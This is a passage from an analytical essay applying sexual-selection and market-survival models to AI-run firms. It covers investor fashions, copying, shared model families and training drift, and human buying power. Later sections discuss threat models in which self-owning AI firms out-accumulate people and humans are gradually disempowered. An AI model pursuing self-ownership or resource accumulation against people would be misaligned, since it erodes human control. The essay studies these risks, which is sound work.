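Runaway would require customers to demand an ever larger improvement on whatever they already had, so simply getting used to better service would not be enough. Suppose customers have a specific ideal reply time, which follows what they have experienced. If replies become ten seconds faster, the ideal also becomes ten seconds faster, and the gap between what customers want and what they get stays the same. Meanwhile, each further second saved costs the firm more. Under Lande and Arnold's condition for fixed ideals, the ideal would have to move by more than ten seconds, but a ψ of 1 moves it by only ten.

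### Investors who buy what others will want

Three market processes might make preferences and traits reinforce each other among AI-run firms. All three are inferred from the logic of these models and from evidence about people, shares and songs, not from observations of AI-run firms evolving.

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice of all the competitors. A sensible competitor would try to guess what the others would guess, rather than pick the faces they liked best or even those they thought most people liked best.

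An investor who buys a share in a bad firm can therefore gain from its appeal to the next buyer, just as a woman who chooses a cad gains from her sons' appeal to other women. Cowen's customers lack this kind of gain. Cowen leaves open whether models used in finance will evolve more like consumer models or military ones.

Suppose that a share in an AI-run firm pays $5 a year and investors require a return of 10 percent. To someone who never sells it, the share is worth $50. But if charming AI managers are in fashion and an investor expects to sell the share for $80 in a year, it is worth

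(5 + 80) / 1.1

or about $77. The firm could issue new shares at this price and use the money to expand, even if none of its investors cared about charm. Other firms would then have a reason to make their AI managers charming, and a few more successes could raise what investors expect the next buyer to pay.

Ownership could also create something close to Fisher's covariance, because investors who like charming firms tend to own them. Suppose charming firms make up $20 million of a $100 million market, and these investors own all of them. If the price of those firms doubles while everything else stays the same, the investors own $40 million of a $120 million market, and their share has risen from 20 percent to a third. Because charming firms did well, the investors who prefer them have more money to put into the next one.

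Profits limit this process. If the firm never earns enough to pay more than $5 a share, someone who paid $80 will eventually be disappointed, and the enthusiasts' buying power will fall with the price. Investors who care only about profit can also sell to the enthusiasts at a high price, making it harder for the fashion to raise the price further. This is one reason to expect the process to be weaker in large listed firms, where Berk and van Binsbergen found that investors' moral tastes hardly affected the cost of capital.

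A fashion for a useless trait would therefore probably end in a slump, but some of its effects might last. A firm that used expensive shares to pay for a hundred branches would still have the branches after its share price fell. If the branches covered their running costs, they and the charm could survive.

### Buyers who copy buyers

Some animals copy each other's choice of mate, and Bailey and Moore list this among the social effects that could contribute to runaway selection. People also copy each other's choices, and in the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how copying affects a market.

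Salganik and his colleagues invited more than 14,000 people to a website with 48 songs by little-known bands. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others into eight separate "worlds", and each person also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

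When people could see earlier downloads, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs became less popular. The hits also differed between worlds, which made success harder to predict. A song that ranked 26th among people who chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some influence, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

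For AI-run firms, this suggests that copying could make the winners partly a matter of luck. The size of the effect would depend on how people copied. Suppose that 40 percent of customers buy from whichever firm is currently the largest, while the rest choose on merit. If 45 percent of the independent customers prefer firm A to its only rival, and A is already ahead, its share of the market is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.67

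If A had started behind, its share would be only 0.27. With this much copying, a firm that started ahead could keep its lead as long as a sixth of the independent customers preferred it.

If the copiers instead chose each firm in proportion to its current market share, they would only slow the movement of A's share toward 45 percent, the level that the independent customers favour. In a small market, chance could still push A's share some distance from that level.

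Either form of copying strengthens a firm's lead, which is different from strengthening a trait. The songs in the experiment were fixed, so none could take on another's features, and nobody tested whether participants came to want more of whatever the hits had in common. For a market to produce runaway, rivals would also have to copy the leading firm's features, and customers who had met those features everywhere would have to want more of them than before.

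Rivals copy successful firms, but they often cannot tell which features brought the success. They might imitate a leader's chatty manner when the leader had won through early luck. It is much less certain that customers would then develop a stronger taste for chatty firms. People sometimes tire of a kind of song they hear everywhere, and if customers tired of chattiness in the same way, ψ would be negative.

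Copying is thus good evidence that the same human tastes can lead to different markets, but weak evidence for runaway selection. An early lead matters most when quality is hard to judge, and would matter less for a firm whose customers could quickly find out that a competitor served them better.

### One model on both sides of the sale

An AI developer could supply the same model family to an AI-run shop and to the shopping agents that advise its customers. One update might then change both how the shop sells and what the agents prefer. Suppose a new version writes in a warmer tone and also rates warmly written offers as more trustworthy. The shop would acquire a trait at the same time as its customers' agents acquired a preference for it.

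This is potentially the closest counterpart to *B*, and it could arise more easily than in animals. Lande and Arnold's derivation of the condition for runaway assumes that no gene affects both the male's trait and the female's preference, so choosy mating has to create the link between them. Geneticists call a gene pleiotropic when it affects several traits. An AI model that both writes and judges offers could have a pleiotropic link from the beginning, without any partner choice to create it.

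The models' measured preference for model-written text makes a link between preferences and traits plausible, but does not establish one, because a preference that all models share creates little covariance across model families. For preferences and traits to covary across families, the family with the warmest sellers would also need to have the advisers that most prefer warmth. Preferences and traits might instead covary over time, if successive versions of all families moved in the same direction, with sellers and advisers changing together.

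For a joint change to become a runaway, the success of one version must also influence the next. If the update makes shops warmer and agents fonder of warmth, but the next update changes neither any further, the market shifts once and stays there.

Market share could do this if selling more products helped a developer to advise more buyers. Suppose that there are two model families, P and Q, and that agents of each family send 60 percent of purchases to shops that run on their own family. If each family advises half of all buyers, P's shops make half of all sales. If P comes to advise 70 percent of buyers, its shops' share of sales becomes

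0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

When P's share of advice rises by 20 percentage points, its share of sales rises by only four. The process would continue only if each extra point of sales brought P more than five further points of advice, which is hard to imagine. If agents sent 90 percent of purchases to their own family, the threshold would fall to 1.25 points, which a developer that bundled the two services might reach. Current models probably favour their own family far less.

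Training is a more likely route. Developers could train a new version on records of past sales, including which offers agents accepted. Shops running on the new version would learn to write what the old agents had liked. If the new agents learned from the same records, they might treat the most often accepted style as a sign of a good offer and like it even more. Through this preference drift, each version would strengthen both the trait and the preference, and customers would have no role except paying.

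A developer could interrupt this process by training its shopping agents on customers' later satisfaction, or on choices people made without an agent. Customers could also switch to another agent if they noticed that the warm shops were serving them worse.

Several kinds of data could confirm the shared-model process:

- **Sellers and advisers from many versions.** Researchers would have each version write offers based on the same product facts, and separately choose among a fixed set of offers that varied in warmth. They could then plot each version's preference for warmth against the warmth of its own writing, much as Mead and Arnold describe plotting daughters' preferences against sons' ornaments. An upward slope would be evidence of covariance. The set of offers must stay the same, because otherwise a change in the offers could look like a change in preference.
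- **Changes around an update.** The shops' style and the agents' choices should shift together on the day of the update, while shops and agents that still use the old version stay the same. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash during Allouah and colleagues' shopping experiment, the agent's purchases changed abruptly. The researchers measured only the buying side, so they could not see whether shops run by the same model would have changed with it.
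- **Sales records that identify both models.** Agents should buy from shops of their own family more often than one would predict from how well those shops sell to everyone and how much those agents like AI-written offers in general.
- **Several updates in a row.** To show runaway and not just a single jump, the trait and the preference would have to keep strengthening each other from version to version. The effect should weaken or disappear when a developer removes sales outcomes and agents' choices from the training data.

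Researchers would also need a comparison group of people who shop for themselves. If these people moved toward the warmer shops as much as the agents did, the update might simply have made the shops better. If only the agents moved, and customers who later compared the offers preferred the ones their agents had rejected, the case for non-human feedback would be much stronger. Outside researchers could run the test on sellers and advisers with ordinary access to the models, but developers, shops and shopping platforms hold most of the sales records.

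## Whether people with human tastes keep their buying power

Selection also acts on the customers and investors who choose among firms. A customer who insists on a candid firm may pay more, and an investor who favours candid firms may earn less. Over time, the people whose choices sustain such firms could control a smaller share of all spending, even if their tastes never change.

In Lande's model of runaway selection, choosing cost a female nothing, but for real choosers the search itself is costly.

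### What a costly preference needs to survive

Even a tiny cost undoes Fisher's process in the standard models. Day (2000), in *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Costly Female Preferences*, shows why with equations much like Lande's. Let *y* again be the average preference for long tails and β the net selection on tail length, now with the factor of one half included. Because searching harms the female, selection also acts on the preference directly, and pulls it toward zero with a strength of *by*, where *b* measures how costly it is to choose. The two averages then change at the following rates:

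tail length: *G*β − *Bby*

preference: *B*β − *Hby*

Here *G* is the genetic variance of tail length, *H* is that of the preference, and *B* is the covariance between them. If *B* is smaller than both variances, as Day assumes, both rates are zero only when β and *y* are both zero. Females end up mating at random, and males return to the tail length at which they survive best. A smaller cost slows this but doesn't change the outcome.

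In 1991 the biologists Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee found a way for the preference to survive. Mutations are more likely to spoil an elaborate tail than to improve it. If they shorten the average tail by *u* in each generation, selection has to keep lengthening tails just to hold them steady, and through the covariance this also keeps pulling the preference up. Subtracting *u* from the first of Day's rates gives a preference that settles at

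*y* = *uB* / [*b*(*GH* − *B*²)]

With invented values of *G* = 1, *H* = 0.5, *B* = 0.1, *b* = 0.05 and *u* = 0.1, the preference settles at about 0.41. Doubling the cost, *b*, halves the preference, and removing the mutations, *u*, reduces it to zero.

Day gets a similar result from migration. If the best tail length differs from place to place, males badly suited to a place keep arriving there, so females always have a variety of males to choose from. Females then prefer long tails in some places and short tails in others, even if the average preference across the species is zero.

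A preference without such renewal can still look healthy for a while. In simulations in *Evolution of female multiple mating*, weak selection against the preference eroded it so slowly that males' displays became exaggerated for a time, then shrank as the preference declined. Xu, Lerch and Servedio (2023), in *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength*, note that species in nature often lose elaborate traits, possibly because the preferences behind them have weakened.

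Biologists may have overrated the problem, though. According to Mead and Arnold, interest in models of runaway selection waned when it seemed that the process couldn't occur if choosing a mate lowered the chooser's fitness, but later models showed that it could. Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022) distinguish searching for a mate, which lowers fitness, from having a preference, which may not, and every type of ornament they simulated was able to evolve. Similarly, a customer who has already compared two firms loses nothing by picking the candid one if both charge the same.

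The closest market counterpart to biased mutation is a steady supply of firms that get worse, for example because their managers discover that hiding faults is profitable. Customers whom these firms would otherwise cheat therefore keep benefiting from comparing firms. People who pay extra for a firm's kindness to strangers get no such benefit, so their influence has to be renewed in some other way.

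New generations of people could do this, since children grow up with human senses and needs whatever their parents bought. Public spending could too, because a government can raise money from everyone and spend it on what voters want, including voters who have become poorer. A law requiring candour of every firm would instead remove the advantage of buying from a less candid firm, so people who care about candour would no longer fall behind.

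### How quickly a share of wealth shrinks

In the earlier example, candour spread only if more than 30 percent of spending was behind it. Suppose that people who favour candid firms start with half of all wealth, that their wealth grows by 3 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 5 percent, and that spending follows wealth. After *t* years, their share of spending is

1 / [1 + (1.05/1.03)ᵗ]

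The share of buying power held by people with human tastes falls to 30 percent after about 44 years. If AI made the whole economy grow much faster, so that the two rates were 30 and 50 percent, the same fall would take about six years.

| Years | Share at growth rates of 3% and 5% | Share at growth rates of 30% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 33% |
| 10 | 45% | 19% |
| 25 | 38% | 3% |
| 50 | 28% | less than 0.1% |

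These people never become poor. When they cross the threshold in the slower economy, they are about 3.7 times as rich as when they started, so they might not notice that anything has gone wrong until the firms they like begin to shrink.

Renewal can stop the decline, but its pace matters. Suppose a thirtieth of all wealth passes to heirs each year, and half of it goes to people who favour candour, whatever their parents favoured. In the slower economy, the share settles at about 37 percent, safely above the threshold. In the faster one, it settles at about 11 percent, because wealth grows ten times as fast but lifespans are the same. To hold the share at 30 percent, about 2 percent of all wealth would have to pass to heirs in this way each year in the slower economy, and about 13 percent in the faster one.

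Actual heirs probably resemble their parents somewhat, so inheritance would be less effective than this. A government could make up the difference through taxes and public spending, but a yearly transfer of 13 percent of all wealth would be enormous by today's standards.

### Which investors survive in markets

The decline depends entirely on the gap between the two growth rates, and it isn't obvious that human tastes must create one. Economists have studied a related question, whether markets drive out investors with mistaken beliefs. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) analyses who survives in the long run in complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible future event. In these markets, a consumer's survival depends only on their beliefs and their discount factor, which measures how much they value the future compared with the present.

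A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that each investor cares about the logarithm of consumption, so that doubling it is always worth the same. Such an investor reinvests a fixed fraction δ of wealth every year and divides it among possible events according to how likely they seem. When one of those events happens, the ratio of investor 1's wealth to investor 2's changes by a factor of

(δ₁ × *p*₁) / (δ₂ × *p*₂)

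where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two had given to that event.

Suppose candid firms do well in half of all years, but their admirers expect them to do well in 60 percent. Compared with an equally patient investor who knows the true odds, the admirers typically lose about 2 percent of their relative wealth a year. If other investors spend 5 percent of their wealth each year and reinvest the rest, the admirers could keep up by spending only 3 percent.

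The formula does not include a liking for candour or wit. In Blume and Easley's model, people get satisfaction from consumption and none from the shares they hold, so it does not cover investors who knowingly accept a 3 percent return when they could get 5. In effect, those investors spend about 2 percent of their wealth each year on the pleasure of supporting firms they like. Their wealth would keep pace with everyone else's if they spent that much less on other things.

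People with human tastes can therefore invest for the highest return and still buy from candid firms, if they save enough to cover any extra expense. But this result depends on strong assumptions. Blume and Easley show that it can fail when markets are incomplete, because investors' attitudes to outcomes, such as their tolerance for risk, can then affect who survives. One way actual markets are incomplete is that hardly anyone can sell a claim on their future wages to insure against being replaced by AI. In a later paper on asset prices, Blume and Easley add that their earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient, so even patient and well-informed investors may not survive.

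Regulators could also slow the losses of people with mistaken beliefs. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) develops a way to judge restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs when traders disagree about the future. An investor who cannot borrow to bet on a favourite firm loses less if wrong about it.

### When people's work stops earning money

Most people buy things with their wages, so they could lose buying power without making any mistakes as investors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies have served people reasonably well because they needed people, both as workers and as customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and labour has received about 60 percent for over a century. They expect AI to weaken both roles:

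1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at most kinds of work. Firms that insist on human workers or close human oversight lose out to firms that don't.
2. Workers receive a falling share of income. Unless governments redistribute far more than they do now, households then have less to spend relative to the rest of the economy.
3. Firms have less reason to produce what people want, and AI systems make more of the decisions about suppliers, investment and purchases.
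4. People have fewer resources with which to resist, while companies that profit from the change can use theirs to influence politics and culture.

Wages could collapse with little warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

People would lose other kinds of influence along with their wages. A strike achieves little if AI systems can do the strikers' jobs. If AI could write a tobacco company's advertisements, the company would no longer have to pay extra to people who dislike writing them.

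Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than today while their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero, much like the investors who grew 3.7 times as rich and still fell below the threshold. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because it isn't profitable to maintain the supply chains people depend on.

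The argument describes a mechanism and does not estimate how likely it is. The 60 and 70 percent figures show how much people matter to the economy now, but they can't show how far or how fast that will change. Much depends on who receives the money that workers no longer earn.

### Whether owners can go on spending

If people own all the firms, a fall in wages moves money from workers to human shareholders, who can go on buying from whichever firms they like. Ownership also gives them a reason to stay in charge. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that the human owner of an AI-run company will not be inclined to let its assets serve an AI system's private goals.

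This reply rebuts the claim that people must lose their buying power as soon as they lose their wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live on capital income, redistribution or a universal basic income, but still expect them to play a smaller part in economic decisions.

One reason most people could lose their buying power is that few own much capital. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an invented scenario in which robots become the main producers and consumers, and the only people who still matter economically are the tiny fraction who own robots. Ownership could become this concentrated even if robots had no legal rights. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that richer people and companies can afford more capable AI agents, which get better deals and make their owners richer still. If wealth did concentrate this way,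 the survival of candid firms would depend on whether a few very rich people liked candour.

Human owners also spend some of their wealth on living, which puts them at a disadvantage against owners that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think that some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves. Suppose that people and self-owning AI firms each hold half of all wealth and earn the same return, but people spend 4 percent of their wealth each year while the firms reinvest everything. People's share falls to 30 percent in about 21 years, whatever the return. In Blume and Easley's terms, the firms gain share because they are more patient. Laws requiring every firm to have a human owner would prevent this particular loss, if governments could enforce them.

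An owner can also keep legal title to a firm without having much say in what it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous, and perhaps keep formal authority, but have lost any real influence. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence. A shareholder who could dismiss an AI manager but never has would be in a better position than one who no longer knows how to run the firm without it.

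The most extreme possibility is an economy that no longer produces for people. Businesses usually invest because they expect to sell to consumers eventually, but *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers an outcome in which AI systems mainly produce more AI systems and human consumption falls to zero. It also describes a milder problem, in which shopping agents misjudge what people want so often that prices no longer reflect it. Even wealthy owners' spending would then give producers misleading information about what those owners want.

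Governments could spread buying power more widely through redistribution, if they still wanted to. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens that AI systems process. It argues that a state funded by AI capital, like one funded by oil, does not depend on its citizens' work and so has little reason to look after them. It concludes that governments should pass such taxes early, while they still need their citizens' support.

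The comparison with oil states is useful but overstated. *Position* says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for the two Gulf states. Their governments share much of their oil money through public jobs and subsidies, but give citizens little power to replace them. This looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment. It suggests that in an economy of AI-run firms, a state that no longer depended on its citizens' work could still keep their buying power high for a long time, but that citizens would have few ways to make it do so.

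### What AI systems would reward in each other

If people's budgets became negligible, AI-run firms would sell mostly to one another, and whatever traits those buyers rewarded would spread. Frank's argument about trust implies that honesty toward business partners could survive. In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge went further and argued that competition among many AI systems might produce values that people would recognise.

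He starts with plankton, which remain extremely diverse even though they compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. If competition always favoured one best design, a single super-plankton should have replaced all the others. But an organism that puts energy into one ability has less for the rest, and every new species creates opportunities for others. When one type becomes very common, its rivals gain more by evolving ways to beat it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

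Human values came out of the same sort of competition, Millidge argues. Affection and friendship help individuals to support each other in hard times, play and curiosity help them to learn, and anger makes cheating costly. Societies later turned such drives into ideas like duty and justice, which help large groups to cooperate. He thinks that AI systems could arrive at something similar for the same reasons, but only under six conditions, and he is open about how AI systems might fail to meet them:

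| Condition | Why it supports cooperative values | What could be different with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can band together against a bully | One system might become stronger than all the rest combined |
| Gains from cooperation | Both sides do better by trading than by fighting | Systems with a single narrow goal might have little to trade |
| Cheating is possible but preventable | Many values exist to discourage it | Systems that can read each other's thoughts might not need those values |
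| Memory and reputation | Past conduct affects future deals | AI systems would probably do better than people |
| Good communication | Partners can reach agreements | AI systems would probably do better than people |
| Limited computing power | A rule like "don't steal" is cheaper than working out every case | A system might calculate exactly when cheating pays |

AI systems could also merge with each other, which people cannot do, and then it would no longer be clear who was cooperating with whom.

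Critics of the talk mostly accept that AI systems might cooperate, but doubt that cooperation would preserve what people care about. Some object that it need not include people. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world with only companies in it would be dead. People evolved to be kind to others of roughly equal power, and their treatment of weaker species is not an encouraging precedent.

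Others distinguish a strategic partner, who cooperates only while they benefit, from a friend, who cares about the other person for their own sake. Millidge hopes that limits on computing power will make AI systems rely on general rules instead of calculating each case. But people routinely drop habits and rules of thumb that stop being useful, and this doesn't take superhuman intelligence. An AI system that followed "don't steal" only as a convenient rule could presumably drop it just as easily.

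These objections seem right about warmth and kindness but weaker when applied to honesty in business. People without money would be worse off than the clients that cleaner fish bite, because they would not be clients at all. AI-run firms might then keep their promises to each other very reliably but have no reason to be pleasant to people.

Millidge says he has no good answers for what people should do about this. He suggests making as many AI systems as possible share human values, so they could band together against the few that don't. He also hopes people will be able to take part more directly by connecting their brains to computers, which is much more speculative.

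### Whether good values are a handicap

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values are themselves a disadvantage in competition. He separates this from the question of whether people can compete as workers, which he thinks they eventually cannot. When a parent hires a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the work serves the parent's values. AI systems might likewise do all the work while still serving human values.

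People with good values would then seem to be on equal terms with others, because they could copy any successful strategy and use the proceeds differently. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. In the wealth example, people who favour candid firms would invest at a 5 percent return like everyone else and later spend the money on what they value.

But if they postpone all their spending as well as investing for the highest return, candid firms get no support from them in the meantime. They could keep their half of all wealth for 44 years and then find no candid firms left to buy from, though new ones might form once the demand appeared. People who invested for the highest return and bought from candid firms along the way would avoid this problem, though they would have somewhat less to reinvest.

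Carlsmith sees several ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or cheat. They may have fragile human bodies to protect, or take more care that their successors share their values, while a less careful rival copies itself freely. He worries most about what he calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources. Locusts might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something could not copy this strategy without giving up what they were competing for.

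The self-owning firms that reinvest everything are a mild version of locusts. People can earn the same returns as these firms, but they can't save as large a share of them forever, because they want the money in order to spend some of it.

Bargaining doesn't help much against locusts. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer fewer weapons, so they have something to agree on, even if agreement is hard to reach. Locusts, however, have no interest in slowing down. Carlsmith therefore thinks the best futures would require limits on competition, at least against such agents, but he finds the necessary control frightening too. A government strong enough to stop anyone from creating locusts could become a tyranny, or stop people from trying anything new. He also leaves open whether a world of locusts would be worthless, since they would still need to be highly intelligent and might be conscious.

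Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Competition can also change what the competitors value, so people who later gain the power to choose may not want what their ancestors would have wanted.

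Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. He gives no estimate of his own but shows how to combine other people's. If each has a 50 percent chance of happening, assuming the others have failed, there is a 12.5 percent chance that none of them happens. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without them, its probability is at least that high.

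If defenders had an advantage, choosers' share of the world's wealth could matter less. A community that could protect its property might trade mostly within itself. The 30 percent threshold would then apply to spending within the community, and candid firms could survive there even if the community owned only a thousandth of the world's wealth. But unless the community already had enough land and energy, it would have to compete with much richer AI-run firms to buy them, and it could lose its independence simply because it couldn't afford them.
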